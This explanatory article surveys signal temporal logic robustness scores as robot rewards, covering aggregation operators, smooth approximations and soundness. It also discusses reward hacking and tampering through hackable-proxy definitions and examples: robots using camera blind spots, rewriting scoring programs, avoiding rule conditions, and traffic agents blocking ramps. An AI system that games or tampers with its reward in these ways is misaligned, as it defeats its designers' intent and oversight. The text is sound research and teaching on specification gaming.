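Mehdipour and colleagues designed their score to reflect every rule while keeping the correct sign. It uses margins between −1 and +1 and has two cases:

- If all m margins are positive, add 1 to each, multiply the results, take the m-th root and subtract 1.
- If any margin is zero or negative, replace the positive margins with 0 and take the ordinary average.

For margins of +0.2 and +1.0, the first formula gives √(1.2 × 2) − 1 = 0.55. For −0.2 and +1.0, the second formula gives (−0.2 + 0) ÷ 2 = −0.1. Positive margins count as 0 once any rule is broken, so standing still can't compensate for being too close. Mehdipour and colleagues prove that the score is sound and that it never falls when a margin rises.

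Varnai and Dimarogonas print the second case differently, replacing negative margins with 0 before averaging, so margins of −0.2 and +1.0 would score +0.5 despite the breach. Since they describe the score as sound in the same paper, this looks like a misprint of "max" for "min". Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, who introduced the score, repeat their own version in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019). They explain there that they use a geometric mean for kept rules because it is sensitive to unevenness, so a single moment close to violation should pull the score down.

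The pull is mild, however. A robot that stands still 1.01 m from a visitor has margins of +0.01 and +1 and scores 0.42. A robot that drives at 1.2 m/s and stays 1.4 m away has margins of +0.4 and +0.4 and scores 0.40, slightly less than the robot that is 1 cm from a breach. If the first robot then drifts 2 cm closer, to 0.99 m, its score drops from 0.42 to −0.005.

Some shadowing also remains. The third and fourth rows of the table both score −0.1, because extra margin on a kept rule doesn't raise the score while another rule is broken. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) makes this criticism, noting that the score sometimes doesn't change when one of its parts does. This is probably harmless for safety rules, since the robot should fix the broken rule first. Dilution may matter more. With ten rules, a single breach of −0.2 scores only −0.02.

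Averaging also changes what an "eventually" rule rewards. Mehdipour and colleagues compare three signals that must exceed 0.5 at some point in a window of four readings. At its highest point, each signal exceeds 0.5 by 0.5, so ordinary robustness gives each a score of 0.5. The arithmetic-geometric score gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, depending on how much of the window each signal spends above the threshold and by how much. In their reading, this score favors satisfying the rule as early and for as long as possible. It would therefore reward a hospital robot for staying in a ward even if the hospital wanted it to visit and move on.

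Lingering can help when conditions are unpredictable. Mehdipour and colleagues planned routes for a simulated robot that had to visit two regions, then added random noise to its controls in 100 simulations. Plans that maximised a smooth approximation to the minimum failed 58% of the time, compared with an average of 41% for plans that maximised the team's own score.

### Smooth approximations and soundness

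Many optimization methods work out which small change would raise a score fastest. This is awkward with the minimum, whose slope changes abruptly when a different rule becomes the worst. A common replacement is the log-sum-exp function, which approximates the maximum as

(1/k) × log(e^(k·a₁) + e^(k·a₂) + …)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the scores, and a larger k gives a closer fit. The minimum has a matching formula.

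Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, explain why replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp gives up soundness. The result is never below the true maximum and is usually above it. Suppose the robot must reach ward A or ward B, and it misses both by 0.05. With k = 10, the log-sum-exp score is −0.05 + log(2)/10, or about +0.02, which wrongly indicates that the robot followed the rule. The largest possible error grows with the number of scores, reaching log(100)/10 = 0.46 for an "eventually" rule over 100 readings. Users can compensate by requiring a score above that error, as Mehdipour and colleagues note of earlier work.

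Gilpin and colleagues use a different formula for the maximum, a weighted average that gives most weight to the highest scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the two missed wards now score −0.05. They keep log-sum-exp for the minimum, where its error makes the score too low. A positive score therefore guarantees that the system kept the rule, but a system that kept the rule can still get a negative score. For example, if the robot keeps two rules by 0.05 each, its score with k = 10 is about −0.02.

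Gilpin and colleagues call this one-way guarantee soundness. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) uses "sound" the same way, and calls a score "reverse-sound" if a negative value guarantees a breach and "complete" if both guarantees hold. It shows that the standard smooth score has these properties only in the limit, as its approximation becomes exact. A score with only the one-way guarantee is enough for a planner that just has to confirm a route is safe, but as a training reward it would penalise some runs that kept every rule.

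*Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses another cautious approximation, called sparsemax robustness. It never exceeds the exact robustness, and users know the largest possible shortfall in advance. Unlike log-sum-exp, it responds only to scores close to the worst one. This shadowing is deliberate and saves computation. On a task in which two robot arms share a hand-off area, the method solved planning problems up to 27 times faster than a comparable log-sum-exp method. The planner also requires each of the main rules to reach a minimum score separately, which prevents shadowing and compensation between them. Separate minimums work for a planner that can handle many constraints at once, but a reinforcement learner usually needs a single reward.

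### Six desirable properties

Varnai and Dimarogonas list six properties that an ideal "and" operation for learning would have. In the table, the results for the minimum and the arithmetic-geometric mean are theirs, and those for the average follow directly from the definitions.

| Property | Requirement | Minimum | Average | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | the sign shows whether the system kept all the rules | yes | no | yes |
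| Idempotence and commutativity | equal scores combine to that same score, and order doesn't matter | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak smoothness | no jumps, and no sudden changes of slope unless rules tie for worst | no | yes | no |
| Shadow-lifting | if all scores are equal and not zero, raising any one raises the total | no | yes | yes |
| Boundedness | the total lies between the lowest and highest scores | yes | yes | yes |
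| Scale-invariance | doubling every score doubles the total | yes | yes | no |

Shadow-lifting only concerns points where all the scores are equal, which is why the arithmetic-geometric mean has this property even though a broken rule can still shadow a kept one.

Weak smoothness is a compromise, because Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no operation can be sound, idempotent and fully smooth at once. Their argument needs only two rules:

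1. Suppose the speed rule has a positive score, and the distance score rises from just below zero to just above it. By soundness, the combined score changes from negative to positive. Since it can't jump, it is 0 when the distance score is 0.
2. This is true however small the positive speed score is. Along the line where distance is 0, changing speed has no effect on the total, so the slope with respect to speed is 0 at the point where both scores are 0. By the same reasoning, so is the slope with respect to distance.
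3. If the operation is smooth there, raising both scores from 0 to a tiny amount ε changes the total by roughly the sum of the two slopes times ε, which is 0. But idempotence requires the total to be ε.

Every formula therefore lacks at least one of these properties. The minimum is not smooth, and the average is not sound. Uzun and colleagues later built a score that is both smooth and sound, so it can't be idempotent. With the small positive constant in their formula set to 0.01, two rules that are each kept by 0.1 get a combined score of about 0.02, where an idempotent formula would give 0.1.

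Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that shadow-lifting conflicts with associativity, the property that rules can be combined in any grouping. If an operation is both idempotent and associative, duplicate scores merge. The sets {1, 1, 1.1} and {1, 1.1, 1.1} then both reduce to {1, 1.1} and receive the same total, although shadow-lifting is meant to give the second set a higher total for its extra progress.

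As a result, scores that remove shadowing can depend on how the designer groups the rules. With margins of −0.2 for distance and +1 for each of two other rules, the plain average is +0.6. If the designer first averages the two other rules and then averages the result with distance, the score is +0.4. Rubric designers can group overlapping criteria this way to limit their influence.

### A score that can fall when a rule improves

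Varnai and Dimarogonas then construct an operation with all six properties. Affeldt and colleagues later found that the original proof of shadow-lifting left out some cases, and they completed it with a computer proof checker.

Any operation with all six properties must be non-monotone, which means that raising one rule's score sometimes lowers the total. Suppose the distance score stays at −1. If the speed score is also −1, the total is −1 by idempotence. By shadow-lifting, raising the speed score slightly lifts the total above −1. But Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that soundness, boundedness, weak smoothness and scale-invariance force the total back towards −1 as the speed score becomes very large. The total must therefore fall at some point as the robot's speed score rises.

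Their formula shows where this happens. If any rule is broken, the total is a weighted average in which the worst rule has a weight of 1 and better rules have smaller weights. A parameter ν controls how quickly the weights shrink, and Varnai and Dimarogonas set it to 3 in their experiment. With one rule stuck at −1 and the other a distance d above it, the total is

−(1 + e^(−4d)) ÷ (1 + e^(−3d))

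The table compares this with the other scores.

| Speed score, with distance at −1 | Minimum | Average | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Varnai and Dimarogonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.8 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.936 |
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.924 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.970 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.998 |

The new score is highest when the speed score is about −0.63. As the speed score rises above that, its weight shrinks faster than the score improves, so the total falls back towards the score of the worst rule. When the robot is touching a person (a distance score of −1), the formula therefore gives a higher score for driving at 3.2 m/s, well over the limit, than for standing still.

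This incentive follows from the formula, and no one has observed the failure in a trained system. It also matters only while the distance rule stays broken. Since the score is sound, any run that keeps both rules scores higher than any run that breaks one, so the best behaviour is still to keep both. But a system that can't stop breaking one rule, or learns to stop much more slowly than with the other, could score higher by leaving the other rule broken too. A larger ν weakens the incentive, but it also brings the score closer to the minimum and its shadowing. With ν at 10, the highest total in this example is about −0.974 instead of −0.923.

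*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* reports the same kind of reversal in "learning robustness", which appears to be this score. It proposes exponential robustness instead, which it describes as sound and as rising whenever any rule improves. Such a score must lack at least one of the six properties.

### Testing the scores in training

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their score on a simulated robot that had to visit each of two small circular regions at least once every 4 seconds while using little energy. The learning algorithm tried random variations of the current plan and moved towards the better ones. Plans that broke the rule received a penalty based on their robustness. Two solutions looked promising, but one required the robot to move slightly faster than it could.

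They compared the minimum, the arithmetic-geometric mean and their new score, running each 25 times at three levels of guidance. The guidance comes from a built-in controller that steers the robot towards the regions on a suitable schedule. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
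| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, learning to satisfy the rule was 20 to 25% faster with the new score than with the minimum. Without guidance, however, only 15 of 25 runs succeeded with the new score, compared with 21 with the minimum. That gap could be partly luck, but it doesn't support the idea that removing shadowing makes learning more reliable. With at least weak guidance, all runs succeeded with both scores, and learning was faster with the new one.

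The arithmetic-geometric mean did worst at every level, even though it has the shadow-lifting property. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the learning algorithm handles sudden jumps in the score poorly. They also suggest that the arithmetic-geometric mean over-rewards large improvements on single rules, whereas their own score favours small improvements across all the rules together. They did not test either explanation separately, and the experiment used only one simple task and one algorithm. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) later compared several scores on robot tasks and used one labelled "NEW", apparently Varnai and Dimarogonas's, to train a robot arm to follow a path that met all its constraints.

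## How a score can rise while compliance does not

A sound score has the right sign for every run, but training on it can produce a robot that breaks the rule more often. Training compares policies by their average score over many runs, and that average can rise while the share of runs that follow the rule falls. An exact definition of gaming therefore has to compare the score that training raises, often called the proxy, with what the designers wanted, often called the true reward.

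### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

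In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because whenever one set of clean rooms scores higher than another, it is worth at least as much to the owner.

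This holds only while the robot makes fixed choices. If it can also choose at random, cleaning the attic half the time has an expected proxy score of 0.5 and an expected true value of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. The worse policy gets the higher proxy score, so the proxy is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this generally happens. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets.

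The proof is simplest for a robot that may pick one of several policies at random before each run:

1. If the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let the robot use the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Raising λ raises both expected rewards steadily.
3. Take any other policy, and suppose that it ties with the λ = 0.6 mixture under the proxy but with the λ = 0.8 mixture under the true reward. The λ = 0.7 mixture then has a higher proxy and a lower true reward than this policy, so the rewards are hackable after all.
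4. Every policy must therefore tie with the same mixture under both rewards, which means that both rank all policies alike.

The theorem for ordinary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, needs a harder proof. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The simple argument above uses only averages over runs, so it also applies to scores for a whole run, such as robustness.

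If a policy is instead chosen from a finite list, Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy exists, one that turns some of the true reward's preferences into ties without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by showing that it fails when the policies' expected visit counts, meaning how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking, or tie them, and a tie makes the proxy constant. A hospital that picks from a list of finished controllers may therefore have a safe but imperfect score available, while a hospital that trains a controller from scratch generally does not.

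The same paper applies the definition to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in simulation but worse in the real world, which can happen even when the reward is correct. Exploitability is also nearly unavoidable for large sets of policies, and limiting the set to a finite number does not rule it out. When engineers compute robustness in simulation, errors can therefore come from either the score or the simulator.

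A system won't necessarily game a hackable score. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every pair of policies that the proxy and true reward rank in opposite order, including policies that training would never reach. For example, an agent that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would earn low proxy reward and high true reward, but they point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do this.

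### Worse than what?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic proxy passes this test. They also want to separate gaming from mediocre results. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or the robot the hospital already uses. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Gaming occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and calls it less strict than the earlier definition.

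In their traffic simulation, the true reward is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with a shorter commute. But the self-driving cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The table gives the true reward in this and four other environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

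| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy every time. The penalty discourages the new policy from visiting situations that the base policy rarely visits, where the correlation between the proxy and the true reward may no longer hold. Training with the penalty beat the base policy in all five environments. However, these results use the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't use it to choose the strength. The penalty also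 discourages good policies that differ from the base policy. On pandemic restrictions, training with the penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different threshold, the value of deploying no agent at all. Anything below it is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic. Even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it, so the paper adds a second reference value to measure how severe the loss is. The choice of threshold matters when, for example, a new hospital robot is worse than the old one but better than having nurses carry everything. Laidlaw and colleagues would call this gaming, while by the standard of Marklund and colleagues the robot is beneficial.

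### Trade-offs, mistakes and tampering

Neither a rising score nor a broken rule necessarily means that the system gamed the score. The table compares four behaviors the delivery robot might learn.

| Behaviour | Distance score | What the hospital wants | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a wider path and arrives 20 seconds later | rises | improves overall | acceptable trade-off |
| Misjudges a corner and gets too close | falls | gets worse | honest mistake |
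| Takes routes where the camera misses people | rises | gets worse | gaming |
| Changes the program that computes the score | rises | gets worse | tampering |

The trade-off is acceptable only because the hospital would rather have the space than the 20 seconds. Likewise, when a better score on one rule offsets a worse score on another, it is a trade-off if the designers would agree to the exchange and gaming if they wouldn't. More practice may cure the mistake, because training already pushes against that behaviour, but it makes gaming worse.

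*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and excludes gaming a reward function. An agent might alter the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains this program, or the information the program receives. One of the paper's examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly.

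Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking. They call the boundary somewhat imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too. The camera's blind spot is close to this boundary. The robot leaves the camera alone, but its choice of route determines what data the scoring program receives. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide such cases differently. They separate systems that exploit a flawed training signal from systems that break limits the designers thought the environment imposed, and they say that these categories overlap. The distinction between tampering and other hacking is still useful for choosing a repair. A better formula can fix a gamed score, but if the robot can rewrite the formula, the hospital has to protect the scoring program.

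### Large margins and rare failures

The delivery robot could follow one of two policies. The steady policy keeps the distance rule with 0.1 m to spare in every run. The erratic policy keeps it with 1 m to spare in 90% of runs and breaks it by 1 m, which means hitting someone, in the other 10%.

| Measure | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Runs that keep the rule | 100% | 90% |
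| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 0.1 | −1 |
| Average with credit capped at 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Average robustness favours the erratic policy although its robot hits a person in one run out of ten. If the true reward is the share of runs that keep the rule, the pair is hackable in the exact sense above. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because every single run has the right sign. The error enters when large margins in good runs offset the collisions in bad ones. If p is the share of runs that keep the rule, the average robustness is

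p × (average margin when kept) − (1 − p) × (average breach when broken)

A higher score would always mean a higher p if the two averages in brackets were the same for every policy. They usually vary between policies, so a policy can gain more from wider margins than it loses from extra failures.

In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), Aksaray, Jones and colleagues treated maximising the probability of keeping a rule and maximising expected robustness as separate problems. They trained policies for both on a simulated agent that moves between squares of a grid and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. In one task, the agent had to reach a corner region within 7 time steps. In the other, it had to visit each of two regions at least once in every window of 2 time units.

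| Task | Trained for | Average robustness | Runs that kept the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region | probability | 0.523 | 99.9% |
| Reach a region | robustness | 1.497 | 100% |
| Keep visiting two regions | probability | 0.084 | 73.2% |
| Keep visiting two regions | robustness | 0.422 | 93.6% |

Policies trained to maximize robustness kept the rule more often than policies trained to maximize the probability of keeping it. This couldn't happen with unlimited training, because the second group would then reach the highest possible probability. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit that robustness gives for near misses, which guided the search.

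These results provide little evidence about the conflict between the steady and the erratic policy. In the reaching task, the agent could get to the deepest square with time to spare, so it hardly had to choose between depth and reliability. Training also used a substitute for robustness, because the algorithm needs a reward that adds up over time. The reward at each step was e^(50r) for "eventually" rules and −e^(−50r) for "always" rules, where r is the robustness of the part of the rule that follows "eventually" or "always". The paper argues that this leaves the best policy unchanged because the logarithm preserves order, but that is true only of single runs, not of averages over runs.

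The two formulas rank the hospital policies in opposite order. Suppose each run earns one such reward. Under the "always" formula, a margin of 0.1 earns −0.007 and a margin of 1 earns almost 0, but a breach of 1 earns about −5 × 10²¹, so the steady policy scores far higher. Under the "eventually" formula, a margin of 0.1 earns 148 and a margin of 1 earns about 5 × 10²¹, so the erratic policy would score higher even if it succeeded only once in a billion billion runs. The repeated-visits task used the "always" formula, which gives almost no credit for extra margin, and this may have contributed to the good result.

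Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, state conditions under which the two goals agree. They cover only rules of the form "eventually A" and make three assumptions:

- Each state in the model settles whether A holds, so no state mixes successes and failures.
- Robustness has a lower and an upper limit.
- States nearer to the target, or deeper inside it, are at least as likely to exceed any given robustness value.

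Under these assumptions, they say, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest probability of success. Their proof changes the probability of success while holding the spread of margins fixed, but real policies can change both at once. For example, a robot might be 1 m outside a ward with one move left. A side door always puts it 0.1 m inside. A ramp puts it 1 m inside nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves it where it is. This example meets all three assumptions, but the ramp has the higher expected robustness (0.8 against 0.1) and the lower chance of success. The conclusion needs a further condition, for instance that every policy has the same average margin in successful runs and the same average margin in failed runs.

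In experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used robustness without the exponentials, maximising robustness didn't conflict with maximising the probability of success. On a simple reaching task, both kinds of training produced policies that always succeeded. On a task of repeated visits, after 1,200 practice runs each, training for robustness succeeded in every test run and training for probability in none. The researchers add that if nothing can satisfy a rule, every policy has zero probability of success, so maximising probability may return any policy, while maximising robustness gets as close as possible to satisfying the rule.

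The most direct fix is still to maximise the probability of keeping the rule, because this removes the incentive to gamble for large margins. Its drawbacks are the lack of guidance seen in these experiments and that it treats clearances of 1.01 m and 1.50 m as equally good.

Risk measures still use the margins but focus on the bad runs. For robustness, the value-at-risk at 5% is the score at the edge of the worst 5% of runs, and the conditional value-at-risk is the average score within that 5%. Both are −1 for the erratic policy and 0.1 for the steady one. Over the worst 25% of runs, however, the erratic policy averages 0.2 and again scores higher than the steady one, because 15 of those 25 percentage points are successes. Choosing a small share avoids this but requires a lot of data, since the worst 1% of 1,000 runs is only ten runs.

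Cleaveland and colleagues use such measures after training to compare controllers for a small racing car and for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. They compute an upper bound on the risk from recorded runs, and describe the choice of measure and level as a way to adjust the assessment between the average and the worst case. The bound holds with high probability for the simulated system, but for the real vehicle they must add an allowance that depends on how closely its movements match the simulation.

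Capping credit is simpler. If margins above 0.1 m earn no extra credit, the erratic policy averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01 and scores lower. With any cap above about 0.22 m, it scores higher again. But a low cap removes the reason to leave more room where sensors are poor, and if two safe routes both reach the cap, the robot can't learn from the score which is safer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea of a cap to timing. They maximise the probability that a run could be delayed by a chosen amount and still keep its rule, so spare time beyond that amount does not raise the score. They acknowledge that this objective does not measure how far the signal is from its limits. Their alternative maximises the expected value of the worst robustness over all delays up to the chosen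 amount. This includes distance from the limits, but because it is an average, large margins in some runs can again offset failures in others.

### Keeping a rule by avoiding its condition

The hospital's next rule is "if a person is within 5 m, go no faster than 1 m/s". Since "if A then B" means "not A, or B", the rule's robustness at each moment is the larger of distance − 5 and 1 − speed. A robot that slows to 0.5 m/s beside a patient scores 0.5, while one that stays 8 m from everyone scores 3 at any speed. Standing still next to the patient scores only 1, so the robot can always score higher by keeping more than 6 m away from people.

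Vacuous satisfaction means keeping an "if A then B" rule by making sure A never happens. The robot can learn this habit from its score early in training. At 4.5 m from a person, it scores −0.5 whether it drives at 2 or 3 m/s, because the distance term is larger in both cases. It can therefore raise its score by backing away slightly, but not by slowing down slightly.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on the true reward. If the hospital cares only about the rule, the two robots are equally good because both always follow it, and preferring the distant one is not gaming under the definition of Skalse and colleagues. If the true reward also includes deliveries, a robot that parks in the basement raises its score while serving the hospital worse. It also does worse than any working base policy, so it counts as gaming under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition too. But it is roughly as good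 as having no robot, so it is not detrimental by the standard of Marklund and colleagues. Keeping away from people is sometimes the right choice, for instance when an empty corridor leads to the same ward.

Engineers who test control systems have a check for this, set out in the 2016 paper *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The paper considers rules about requests and responses, such as "always, during the first 5 seconds, if a request arrives, an acknowledgement follows within 10 seconds". A recording in which no request arrives satisfies this rule without testing it. The check rewrites the rule to say that its "if" part never holds, and labels a recording vacuous if it satisfies the rewritten version. The paper distinguishes these cases from rules that are vacuous by their own wording, because here the problem comes from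 the rule and the system together. For the robot, the rewritten rule is "never within 5 m of a person", and the check flags every run that satisfies it.

The flag needs interpretation. A night run through empty corridors is flagged as vacuous even though it is harmless, while a robot that avoids patients all day is not flagged if it passes someone once at 4.9 m. If the flag were part of the reward, the robot could earn credit by seeking people out. It is safer to apply the flag to finished policies, in test runs where someone stands on the only route to the ward. These scenarios take work to design, and they provide no evidence about situations the testers left out.

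A cap helps here as well. If the speed rule can earn at most 0.5, keeping 8 m away scores no higher than slowing down beside a patient. The robot then gains nothing by staying away, but it still gains nothing by working. To reward work, the hospital has to add a rule such as "eventually, within 30 minutes, be within 0.5 m of the ward door". A robot parked 40 m from the door scores −39.5 on this rule. If the combined score is the minimum of the two rules' scores, it is also −39.5. The designers must therefore write down a purpose they had taken for granted and decide how to combine it with the other rules.

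### Deep breaches and long breaches

Suppose that in one run the robot is 0.2 m too close to a patient for 10 seconds, and in another it is 0.5 m too close for 1 second. The second run is worse when scored by the largest breach, but the first is worse when scored by the integral, which here is the size of the breach multiplied by its duration (2 metre-seconds against 0.5).

A robot can game each measure. If the score is the largest breach, a robot that has once been 0.5 m too close can stay that close for the rest of the run without worsening its score. If the score is the integral of the breach over time, the robot can improve it by moving faster. Raising its speed from 0.5 to 2 m/s on the same path shortens the first run's breach to 2.5 seconds and cuts the integral from 2 to 0.5, but the robot still passes just as close to the patient, and at a higher speed. A score that adds up over time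 can also reward ending a run early, which is a known problem in scoring self-driving cars.

The definition of hackability is less helpful here than with the steady and erratic policies. It is symmetric, so it can show that the two measures disagree but not which one is wrong. That depends on the harm the hospital wants to prevent. The closest approach matters most for preventing collisions, but time spent nearby also matters if the hospital is worried about the robot spreading infection. Until someone decides which harm to prevent, neither score can be called gamed, because there is no true reward to compare it with.

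One compromise is to raise the depth of the breach to a power before adding it up over time. A power of 1 gives the ordinary integral, and higher powers give more weight to deep breaches.

| Power | 0.2 m for 10 s | 0.5 m for 1 s | Worse run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | the long breach |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | the long breach |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.125 | the deep breach |

The ranking of the two runs reverses when the error is raised to a power of about 2.5. Squaring the error, a common choice in engineering, ranks the long breach as worse, and a designer who squares out of habit makes that decision without noticing. The hospital could instead set two limits, such as never more than 0.3 m too close and never too close for more than 3 seconds at a time. Each run then breaks one limit, and readers can see which in the log. For training, the hospital still has to decide how many seconds of crowding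 are as bad as 10 cm of extra closeness.

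## Rewards built from formal specifications

Robustness is hard to use directly as a reward because it describes a whole run, while most learning algorithms need a reward after every action. Suppose a hospital has written its robot's rules in STL, and the robot is now 1.4 m from the nearest person. If it has kept its distance all day, its score for the distance rule is positive. If it came within 0.8 m of someone this morning, the score is −0.2, and nothing it does now can raise it. The same action from the same position therefore leads to different scores, depending on earlier events that the robot's sensors no longer show.

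Most algorithms assume the Markov property, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. They use this assumption to estimate how much future reward each situation is worth. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that a reward which depends on history can make learning unstable or prevent it from settling.

One answer is to give the learner its recent history as an extra input, as Aksaray and colleagues did in their grid experiments. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh objected in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019) that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. On a grid of 25 squares, a robot has up to 15,625 possible three-step histories and almost 10 million five-step ones.

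### Paying at the end of the run

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) give the robustness as a reward once, at the end of each run. Their algorithm needs no other feedback. It tries a batch of slightly different runs, gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and moves the policy towards the weighted average. They write the rules in a logic related to STL in which time windows are optional.

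They offer this method as a remedy for reward hacking, another name for gaming. In their example, an office robot earns a reward whenever it picks up rubbish, so it may learn to make a mess first. Rewarding robustness for "eventually the floor is clean and stays clean" removes that incentive. "Eventually" takes the largest value in the run instead of adding up successes, so cleaning the floor twice scores no more than cleaning it once.

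Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with three joints. The first task was to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, and the second was to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two hand-made rewards, one that gave fixed points for goals and collisions and one that added up weighted distances. On the first task, the carefully tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did much better than either, and the fixed-points reward never produced a useful policy. However, the researchers measured all the results by robustness, which favours the policies trained on it.

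Their test on a real robot avoids this problem. The robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster and let go at the right moment. After 80 rounds of training with ten runs each, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials. The policy trained on a hand-made reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. But the test included only one hand-made reward, and the researchers set its weights by hand because a full search would have taken too long on a physical robot. That reward also gave the arm credit for staying far from the toaster at all times, even while the arm was reaching for the slot.

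Because the rule's parts are joined by "and", only the worst part affects the reward. Li and colleagues consider this shadowing, described earlier, a strength because it directs learning to whatever currently limits the robot. They also warn that if the parts have different scales, the robot may work on only one of them, so they rescaled the gripper's scores by hand.

People can also make errors when they translate a rule into a formula. For "never touch the table or the toaster", the score should be the smaller of the two clearances, but the formula in the paper takes the larger. A robot trained on that formula could reach into the toaster without penalty as long as its arm stayed well away from the table. The formula is probably a misprint, since the researchers say they generated the reward automatically.

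Rewarding the learner only once, at the end of a run, also gives it little guidance. If the hospital robot makes thousands of movements during a delivery and then receives a score of −0.2, the score doesn't show which movement caused the breach. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh make this objection, noting that the final score affects every state in the run equally.

### Scoring short windows

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh solve this by computing robustness over short windows of the run. For a rule of the form "always A", the reward at each step is the robustness of A from that step to the end of the current window.

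Balakrishnan and Deshmukh tried this on the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The usual reward is 1 point for every step with the pole within 12° of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and a penalty otherwise. Policies trained on it typically let the cart drift to one side, because the run ends after a fixed number of steps, before the drift matters. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh call this reward hacking. Their rule required the pole to stay within 2° and the cart within 0.5 units, and the cart to repeatedly come almost to rest. With windows of 15 steps, the new policy balanced the pole for longer early in training. They report balancing time and reward but did not measure drift, so it is unclear how much the new rule reduced it.

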